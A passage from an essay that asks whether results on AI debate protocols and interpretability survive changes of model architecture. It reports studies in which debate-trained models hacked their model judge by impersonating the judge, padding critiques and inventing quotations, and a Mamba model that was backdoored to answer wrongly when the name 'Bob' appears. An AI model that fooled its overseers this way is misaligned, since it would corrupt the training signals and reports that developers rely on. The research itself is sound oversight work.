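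Some of the models did correct themselves, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping. The results show more clearly how much model judges differ from each other, even though they read identical transcripts and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, are all transformers. If a finding doesn't carry over from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a new architecture.

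*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and larger study, had the same problem. It used about five million model calls on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, again without training, and four models of equal or lesser ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. Most judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Without hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, less accurate.

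Debate's advantage over consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a consultant with a randomly assigned answer argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who always hears both sides should do better than a judge who, half the time, hears only the wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models were poor judges because companies fine-tune them to answer questions, not to weigh two opposing arguments. If so, a developer could try to correct the weakness in a model of any architecture by training it on debates. But the measured accuracies would still apply only to the models tested.

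Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to get beyond single models by fitting a trend across many. In their debate game, untrained models of different abilities argued over questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around tempting falsehoods, while others judged. More capable judges did better, and it made little difference how capable the debaters were. The researchers then imagined a chain of overseers in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. For a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, they estimated that every link would hold 51.7% of the time. (In chess, a player with a lead of 400 points should score about 10 out of 11.)

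The trend is hard to extend to a new kind of AI because the general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. A state-space chatbot could be rated there, but a system that doesn't chat couldn't. Even for a chatbot with a new architecture, one would have to assume that a general rating predicts skill at judging debates in the same way as before, and Gemma-3-4B's collapse gives some reason to doubt that.

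### A critic for a weaker judge

Developers increasingly train models on rewards that another model assigns, so it matters whether debate can improve those rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it, and a copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. None of the models had been trained for the task.

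The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters had written.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
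|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had no real advantage and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

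The numbers are very fragile. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, with no change to the models. The two conditions transfer more easily to other architectures, because neither is defined in terms of language models. A developer with a new system could use questions with known answers to measure whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what it reads. The second measurement requires a judge that writes out its reasoning, which a model that reasoned in internal vectors would not do.

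The experiment also may not count as debate. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the work, a reader objected that it sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than an adversarial contest, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The critic in the experiment had no reason to mislead anyone, so the work is evidence about how useful a second opinion is, and much weaker evidence about how a judge would cope with a debater trying to deceive it.

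### Agreement instead of argument

In July, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, proposed that instead of debating, two models should look together for the crux of their disagreement, with each free to adopt the other's answer. They tested two pairs, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and again there was no training. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after the models had tried to resolve their disagreement, 57.0% when each model made its case without interacting with the other, 49.2% after a debate, and 19.6% with no help.

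The debate figure is less impressive than a comparison with the 50% expected from random guessing suggests, because a judge who always sided with the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. The two models, rather than the judge, also settled most of the questions. They reached agreement on at least 96% of them, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases.

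This result is therefore the most dependent on today's language models. Jiang and colleagues call their protocol "structurally safer than standard debate", but they assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a dishonest model would be a problem for both protocols. Current chatbots are trained to be cooperative and meet this assumption fairly well. There would be no grounds for making the assumption about an unfamiliar architecture, and if it were false, a judge who accepts nearly every consensus would offer no protection. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage with better judges, beating debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but losing by about 3 points for stronger ones when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers.

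### Debaters that learn from rewards

All these experiments rely on models following instructions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that the experiments work only because existing language models will argue truthfully or untruthfully on request, so the results assume that a model can imitate a dishonest AI reasonably well. A network trained only on games or video could not follow an instruction to lie. Researchers would have to teach it to debate by rewarding it for winning, as was originally proposed.

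Few researchers have trained debaters this way. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to report that this training made a judge more accurate, with the 4% gain mentioned earlier. They also had to train a better-calibrated judge because, as one of the team explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

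In the most informative training experiment, from August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The same model played both Alice, who solved each problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right, and its verdict set the rewards. In the baseline, Alice had no critic.

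Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training she did this almost every time. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on a task without known answers a developer wouldn't know to stop training when accuracy peaked.

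Bob also learned to fool the judge. When his critiques could be any length, he wrote very long ones and won almost every time, so the researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. The researchers think that players trained by debate will learn to hack the judge by default unless something restrains them.

Much of this could happen without a language model. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers. She did so early in training, but the rewards soon overrode the prompt and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Her behaviour here depended on the rewards rather than on her willingness to follow instructions, and developers can train any kind of network with rewards. Fooling a fixed judge doesn't require language either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained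 only against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that a system trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find the flaws in that source unless developers add something to prevent it.

The 150-word limit suits a judge that is impressed by long critiques, but another judge would have other weaknesses, which the limit might not address. The training also started from a model that could already do mathematics and write criticism. The judge and the debaters came from the same model family, with similar architectures and training data, which the researchers list as a limitation. After a change of architecture, a developer would probably have the old kind of model judge the new kind, and no one has published a test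 of whether that works.

Results about human judges are the most likely to still apply if another architecture replaces the transformer, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI developers to rely on model judges for training. A single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens, which people can't judge quickly, so they would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the outcomes and revise the protocol. Human judges would therefore seldom decide a debate during training, and the results about the model judges that usually would are tied to particular models.

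### Debates that last only a few turns

The results of these experiments may not extrapolate well, even if dangerous AI turns out to be a transformer language model. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we're not in the right regime yet", because when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the debate breaks down within a few turns. People can debate for hours, through dozens or hundreds of points, and Irving expects a superintelligent model to be able to do so too.

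The experiments support his view that extra turns do little at present. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one in 2024 and found no significant effect. Elasky and colleagues removed all but the opening speeches, and in the pairs where the critic had helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The one exception is the August training experiment, in which letting Alice reply to Bob helped a deliberately weakened judge but not a normal one.

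Extra turns could also have failed to help because the questions were easy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who also found no benefit from extra turns, note that in theory longer debates should help only on problems more complex than the school arithmetic they used. If that is the reason, extra turns would help existing models on harder tasks, whereas Irving's explanation implies that better models are needed.

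In both cases, the experiments have barely tested the repeated narrowing of a dispute that makes the theorems powerful. Finding one bad clause among 1,024 by repeated halving takes ten rounds. If the debate breaks down after three, the judge still has 128 clauses to read. Short debates also give a dishonest debater little room to build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, the problem that defeated the human debaters in 2019. This best-known failure of debate could therefore be absent from current results only because current models can't argue for long enough to produce it. The debate findings may stop holding once transformers improve, even without the change of architecture that might invalidate interpretability findings from today's models.

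### Running a protocol again on a new system

A defender of protocols can accept all of this and still have a good answer. The procedure is what needs to last, not the accuracy figures, since anyone can run it on the next system to get new figures.

Debate experiments that involve no training are already largely independent of the models' architecture. Any network that reads and writes text could take part, whether or not it uses attention. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released a software package in which a debater is any program that takes the text so far and an assigned answer and returns more text. The user supplies the models and a set of questions with known answers, and the package runs the debates and scores the results. Sudhir's team demonstrated it with 100 questions, one judge model and a handful of debaters. Elasky and colleagues built their 2026 experiments on code that Arnesen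 had written for the 2024 ones, so the same code, with substantial additions, has been used with two generations of models.

Repeating a study with human judges costs more, but still needs only a few hundred participants and a few pages of argument. Repeating the training experiment takes more work. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and they chose the word limits after earlier runs failed. A new architecture would probably need its own trial and error, and developers would need questions with known answers to tell whether accuracy was rising or the judge was being fooled.

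The software also limits the defender's answer, because it requires the debater to respond to the question in text and to argue for whichever answer the experiment assigns. A language model with a different architecture can do this as soon as it is finished, but a system that has learned only from video would first need language added, and any debate would then test that addition as much as the original system.

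## What survived the move to language models after 2018

Both fields have already been through one large change. The first debate experiment, in 2018, used pictures of handwritten digits, and the best-known early work on circuits, in 2020, analyzed a network that classifies photographs. Most work in both fields is now on language models. This was a paradigm change, because the training data and goal changed along with the architecture, which makes it a fairly hard test of what lasts.

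### A debate in pixels

Irving and colleagues wanted AIs to debate in natural language, but they thought the language models of May 2018 were too weak, so they tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, which is hidden from the judge. One debater names the right digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels from the pen stroke, and after four or six the judge decides which of the two digits fits better. The image represents everything an advanced AI might know, and each pixel represents one point in an argument.

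The judge was a small convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image to detect patterns. The researchers trained it in advance to recognise digits from random pixels of the stroke, then left it unchanged. The debaters had no neural network of their own and used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that turn out best. Each debater ran 10,000 samples per move and could query the judge on all of them.

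| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar names no digit | With debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the last column, the liar committed to one wrong digit in each game, but it could try all nine in separate games and needed only one success to win the image. In the column before it, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. Debate helped in both versions, but without commitment about half of the gain disappeared with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. Commitment helps because a liar that has named a 6 must defend a 6 to the end, and the honest debater can choose pixels that a 6 would not have.

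Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was the ban on revealing blank pixels, because an honest debater could otherwise have refuted a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### A teacher that can only split questions

Later in 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran their five tests of iterated amplification, using a hand-written program as the teacher that breaks up the questions. In one test, the model has to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated a given number of times. For 12 shuffles, the teacher asks the model where the item will be after 6, and then where an item starting from that position will be after 6 more. The teacher can look up the result of a single shuffle, so the model learns to handle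 two shuffles, then four, and so on.

Ordinary training on these tasks took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the teacher, depending on the task, because a second model learned to imitate the teacher and did most of the work of splitting questions into smaller ones. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

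The transformer in this experiment was not a language model. The researchers trained it from scratch on strings of 10 to 30 different symbols. The later move to language models therefore changed amplification's data and tasks but not its basic architecture. Moving from shuffles to questions that people care about was harder. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results provided no evidence about whether people can break up real problems in the same way, and they expected that imitating a human teacher might require a high-quality language model.

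### From pixels to sentences

A debater in the digit game can choose a misleading pixel but can't show a false one, whereas a debater using language can say things that are false, vague or irrelevant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from November 2018, called the digit result promising but asked whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying when statements are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion.

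Commitment had been the honest debater's best protection in the digit game, so in debates between people, Barnes and colleagues tried making debaters commit to claims in advance. This worked poorly because the dishonest debater could still choose how to interpret a claim made in words, which is impossible with a digit. The team next added cross-examination, in effect to try to make claims in words as binding as digits had been.

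Irving also changed his mind about the judge, who in the original design said nothing until the end. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he said the judge's silence was obviously wrong, because people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they have understood so far. He had moved to language because he thought most of the uncertainties would only appear there. Four years after the digit game, he had still not built the full system of long, multi-round debates. He remained fairly confident that future models would critique themselves, but was less sure about the rest of the scheme.

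### A curve detector, weight by weight

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, many of them in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014 to classify photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

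Their best example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. They get much of their input from cruder curve detectors earlier in the network. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each crude detector to each later one, with one weight for every relative position in the image. When the two detectors respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, so the later detector fires most strongly when the crude one detects pieces of curve all along the arc. When they respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response.

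In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building curve detectors from it. They used what they had learned from InceptionV1's weights to make a small artificial network, and its neurons responded to test curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's.

Other neurons were much harder to explain. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single connection has to account for 25 combinations. Olah and colleagues traced how one such mixture arises in InceptionV1. One neuron detects cars by combining windows above with wheels below, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It would let a network store more features than it has neurons, and it does little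 harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

### Starting again with attention

Olah later joined Anthropic and worked on the same problem in transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models.

Attention was the main reason the method of reading weights in InceptionV1 didn't carry over directly to transformers. In InceptionV1 the weights between two neurons are fixed, so a researcher can display them as a picture. A transformer's attention heads copy information from one token to another, and how strongly a head connects two tokens depends on the tokens themselves. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each head into two parts that do have fixed weights. The query-key circuit determines which tokens the head attends to,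 and the output-value circuit determines what it does with the information it copies from them.

Information also passes between layers differently. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers could rotate all the directions in this total and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect any single number in it to mean something. But because the layers only add to the total, researchers can multiply out the weights and study one path from input to output at a time.

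The team used these tools to explain how a two-layer model repeats sequences it has seen before. Suppose a story contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs" again. One head in the first layer gives each token a record of the token before it, so "ley" is marked as following "Durs". A head in the second layer matches the new "Durs" to that record and makes "ley" more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head. They checked the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and the heads still found the right place.

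This progress came from much smaller models than before. *Zoom In* had studied InceptionV1, a working image classifier. Twenty-one months later, the researchers were studying toy transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. GPT-3 had 96 attention layers, alternating with MLP layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had found few neurons in them that they could interpret. They did report that large models also form induction heads.

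Much of the earlier interpretability work carried over. Researchers still look for features and the circuits that connect them. They also kept some of their standards of evidence, since testing an attention head on random tokens is much like testing a neuron on artificial curves. Probes needed the least change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces their use on language back to 2015, two years before the transformer. Feature visualisation, which gradually adjusts an image until a neuron fires strongly, works less well on text because a token can't change gradually into another token.

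Neurons with several meanings were a problem in language models too, and researchers devoted much of their later work to solving it. Sparse autoencoders, the most prominent result, built on decades of research into sparse coding. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them by mid-2024 to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

### Back to the image network

Sparse autoencoders then proved useful on the older network, InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five early layers that the original team had catalogued. No single neuron detected curves at certain orientations, and the autoencoders found features for several of these. They also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both.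 This third feature shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. Gorton calls this a very early report, based on examples instead of a systematic count.

The catalogue was therefore incomplete even for the family of neurons that researchers had studied most closely in the network it described. It was also specific to one exact copy of that network. Gorton compared a version rewritten for newer software with the original and found small differences in one layer that changed the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton had to correct these differences before starting.

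Research on InceptionV1 has continued on a small scale. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size from one layer to the next. This result can't transfer to a standard transformer, which has no such branches.

### Scoring the two lines

| | Oversight protocols | Interpretability |
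|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The 2018 theorem still holds, but real debaters still don't play optimally | The InceptionV1 work offered none |
| Method | The basic game survived; researchers changed the rules to cope with language | Probes survived almost intact; reading circuits required new mathematics for attention |
| Finding | The accuracy figures did not carry over | The catalogue of neurons did not carry over, but superposition did |

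Protocols come out ahead on guarantees, more or less by default. The two lines of research are close on methods. The debate procedure was easier to restart because running a debate between chatbots takes little more than a prompt, but making it reliable against a dishonest opponent required new rules and is still unfinished. Circuit analysis was harder to restart, and the range of what it could explain shrank a great deal before growing again.

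The 88.9% accuracy in the 2018 digit game was almost useless for predicting how debate between language models would turn out, because it came from one judge, one set of images and a limit of six pixels. Anyone who took it as a forecast would have expected gains of about 30 percentage points, but when Kenton and colleagues tested language models in 2024, some judges became less accurate after a debate. The game's set-up was a better guide, because its debaters knew something the judge didn't, and in 2024 debate was also most useful when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. But nobody could have known in 2018 that this detail would matter more than the others.

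The liars' tactics were informative too. They changed their story when the rules allowed it, and they found the digits that the judge was worst at ruling out. Human debaters used the first tactic in words in 2019, and the models that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned something like the second. In interpretability, superposition was also a discovery about what goes wrong. The early findings that lasted in both fields mostly described obstacles.

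The catalogue of image neurons was even less useful as a forecast, since curve detectors are no use in a model that takes only text as input. But some of the same features did appear in other image models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, and found that a couple of simple features also formed in models trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal, and all the networks were convolutional. Still, it suggests that features may depend more on the kind of data than on the details of the design. If so, an architecture that replaces the transformer might learn many of the same features from the same text, even if it computes them with different circuits.

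### A change that went debate's way

This is a single case, judged in hindsight. The people who decided what to carry forward were often those who had started the work. Olah helped lead both the InceptionV1 project and the first work on transformer circuits, and Dario Amodei co-wrote both 2018 protocol papers and the 2021 transformer paper. Such researchers had reason to look for ways to keep using their ideas. The published record probably overstates how much survived, because it would not include ideas they dropped without publishing anything.

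The direction of the change matters more. Better language models let debate's inventors use natural language, as they had been waiting to do, while the circuits researchers lost the pictures that had made their weights easy to read. Debate would lose natural language again if models moved from text to video or to reasoning in internal vectors, and nothing that happened after 2018 tests how well the protocol would work then.

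## Language models without attention or without left-to-right writing

The mildest change of architecture is to a new kind of network that still reads and writes text. Part of this change has already happened. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) describes Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, as hybrids, which use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. Researchers have also tried interpretability tools on models with no attention at all and on models that don't write from left to right.

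### Three ways to process a sentence

To predict the next word in "The client signed the lease because the landlord lowered the", a transformer compares the last position with every earlier one and gives each a weight. It might put half the weight on "lease", a third on "lowered" and the rest elsewhere. It then combines information from those positions in these proportions, which makes "rent" a likely next word. The model stores a record of each earlier token so that it can go back to any of them, but these records take up more memory as the text gets longer.

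A state-space model reads the same words in order and keeps only a state of fixed size. Leaving out some details, each token changes the state like this:

new state = a × old state + b × current token

In Mamba, the best-known state-space language model, a and b depend on the token, so the model can learn to retain "lease" and ignore "the". It has to learn this well, because if every step kept 90% of the old state, the trace of a word would shrink to about 12% after 20 more tokens. Before updating the state, Mamba also blends each token with the three before it, a step called a short convolution. RWKV also has a fixed-size state but uses a different update rule. Mamba and RWKV are both recurrent networks, the broad family that transformers displaced.

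A diffusion language model can fill in words out of order. To complete "The client signed the lease because", it starts with a row of masked positions and guesses all the missing words at once. It keeps some guesses, often those with the highest confidence scores, masks the rest again and repeats, so it may settle on "rent" before "lowered", even if "lowered" comes earlier in the sentence. Training hides a random share of the words in a real text and penalises wrong guesses. Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are still transformers, but each position can attend to words on both sides, and the models are trained to fill gaps instead of predicting the next word.

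### The sparse autoencoder loss

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, which is averaged over many activations, as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is an activation, the list of numbers a language model produces at one layer and one position, perhaps 768 of them. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list, z, with one number for each feature. It computes z = ReLU(Ex + b), where E is a matrix and b a vector, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c, where D and c are also learned. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, which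 sets how strongly the loss penalizes the use of features.

Suppose x is (2, 1) and λ is 0.1. Two features with values 2 and 1 could rebuild x exactly, for a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A single feature with value 2 and direction (0.9, 0.5) would give (1.8, 1), for a loss of 0.04 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.24. Training therefore leads to the single feature, despite the small error. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values in z, a rule called Top-K.

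The formula does not refer to attention, and any network with activations can supply x. Researchers still have to choose where in the network to collect x, and that choice was harder in recurrent and diffusion models.

### Borrowed tools on recurrent models

The first broad test of transformer interpretability tools on recurrent models came out in April 2024, four months after the Mamba paper. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three of these tools to Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters.

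Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the average activation on answers that show a behaviour minus the average on answers that don't. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had little effect on sycophancy in either model. Another technique, the tuned lens, estimates from each layer's activations which token the model would predict if it stopped there. As in transformers, the estimates improved steadily from layer to layer.

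The third test is closest to a safety problem. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", then tested whether the probes could detect the truth on hard questions that mentioned Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Its Mamba scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 across tasks. A detector meant to flag the Bob cases as unusual scored 0.79 on Mamba and 0.84 on the transformer.

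Failures also transferred between architectures. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for opposite truth values in a statement and its negation, scored 0.54 on both architectures when the researchers trained it on all the contexts together.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box". The tools probably work mainly because Mamba and RWKV kept the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. All three techniques read from this total or add to it, regardless of whether attention or a recurrent state produced the additions. The result is therefore only weak evidence about a future network without a residual stream. The study also left out circuits, which depend much more on a network's components.

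### The same features, especially the simple ones

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mamba learns the same features as a transformer. They compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia, a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through each model. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. A correlation of 1 means that two features rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

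| What the researchers compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture thus lowered the match by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. The same search among individual neurons found almost no good matches, which suggests that the matches between features were not just luck from searching so many candidates. Matching features also appeared at about the same relative depth. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 most often matched one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

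The closest matches were mostly trivial, however. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but the features with the highest correlations typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Any two models trained on the same text would probably learn those. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any feature for deception would be one of these more complex features, for which the evidence of transfer is weaker.

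In a second comparison, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reached the much stronger conclusion that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. To measure the overlap between two features, they took all the tokens on which at least one fires and calculated the share on which both do. They counted any overlap above 0.35 as alignment, a threshold they chose after looking at the data. The highest overlap was only 0.41, so even the best-matched pair fired separately more often than together.

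The study had no baseline for chance, so the 0.35 figure is hard to interpret. Two unrelated features that each fired on 55% of tokens would overlap by about 0.38. Sparse features should fire far less often than that, but a baseline would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance. The autoencoders also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the larger set gave each Mamba feature more possible matches and may have inflated the alignment.

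They also describe a Mamba feature that responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while the matching Pythia feature responds only to line breaks after times. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces unrelated details together, but concede that a smaller set of features could have the same effect. The 2024 study is still the better evidence, and it supports a more modest claim.

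### A familiar circuit built from other parts

Wang, Ge and colleagues also looked for induction, the circuit that lets a transformer predict "ley" after "Durs" when "Dursley" has appeared earlier in the text. In a transformer, this circuit relies on attention heads. Mamba has no attention heads, but it can also continue repeated sequences.

To find out how, the researchers replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a slightly different text and checked whether the model still made the right prediction. Most of the effect ran through the state in layer 17. Mamba's short convolution combined "Durs" and "ley" and wrote them into the state together, one token late, at whatever word followed "ley". The researchers could not explain the delay.

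Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, found the same delay in nine of the ten small Mamba models that learned a lookup task. To reach the parts inside each layer, the researchers had to load the trained weights into a different implementation of Mamba. The models could not learn the task without the short convolution. Mamba models without the convolution did learn a second task, in which related symbols could be far apart, and they used a two-layer mechanism much like a transformer's.

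Knowing about induction in transformers gave researchers a good guess about what to look for in Mamba, and patching let them check it, but knowing which attention heads perform induction did not help. If this case is typical, knowledge of an algorithm transfers to a new architecture better than knowledge of the circuit that implements it. But induction is one of the simplest circuits anyone has found, and nobody has shown that two architectures would implement something like planning in the same way.

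### Tools for a model's running state

Residual-stream tools can miss information in a recurrent model because later tokens also read from the recurrent state. In Mamba-2 and the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5, this state is a matrix, and each token updates it by writing another matrix into it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's features are vectors, so they can't replace one of these updates. Young therefore built an autoencoder whose features are matrices of the same shape as the updates.

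The test replaced one of the model's own updates with the closest learned feature and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the update did. The figure for a small Mamba-2 model was 88.1%.

Doing better than deletion is a weak test, and the substitute was still some way from the original. In one layer, the median disturbance to the predictions was 0.40 with the learned feature and 1.09 with deletion, where 0 means no change. More seriously, when Young applied the same recipe to a larger model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, the substitutes did no better than chance. Training the autoencoder again from a different random start also reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual features, although the proportions of broad types stayed similar. Researchers have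 a tool for recurrent states, but it doesn't yet work reliably, even on models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Interpreting a model that revises its draft

Diffusion models kept the transformer's components but still required changes to how sparse autoencoders are trained and used. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) could collect activations at masked positions, where the model is still predicting the token, or at visible ones, and they trained a separate autoencoder for each. They also had to decide when to steer, because a diffusion model passes over the whole text many times, whereas a left-to-right model produces each token once. They added the steering vector at every pass.

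The researchers checked the autoencoders by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model. In a left-to-right model, this raises the prediction loss because the rebuilt version leaves something out. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the loss sometimes fell. The researchers treat this as a promising sign, but it is also a reason for caution, since a copy that improves the model's predictions has changed the computation it was supposed to describe. The test may not measure quite the same thing here as it does in left-to-right models.

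The steering experiment compared Dream with Qwen-2.5-7B, a left-to-right transformer of the same size. The score is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the chosen concept, plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency, which is usually negative.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream, masked positions | Dream, visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
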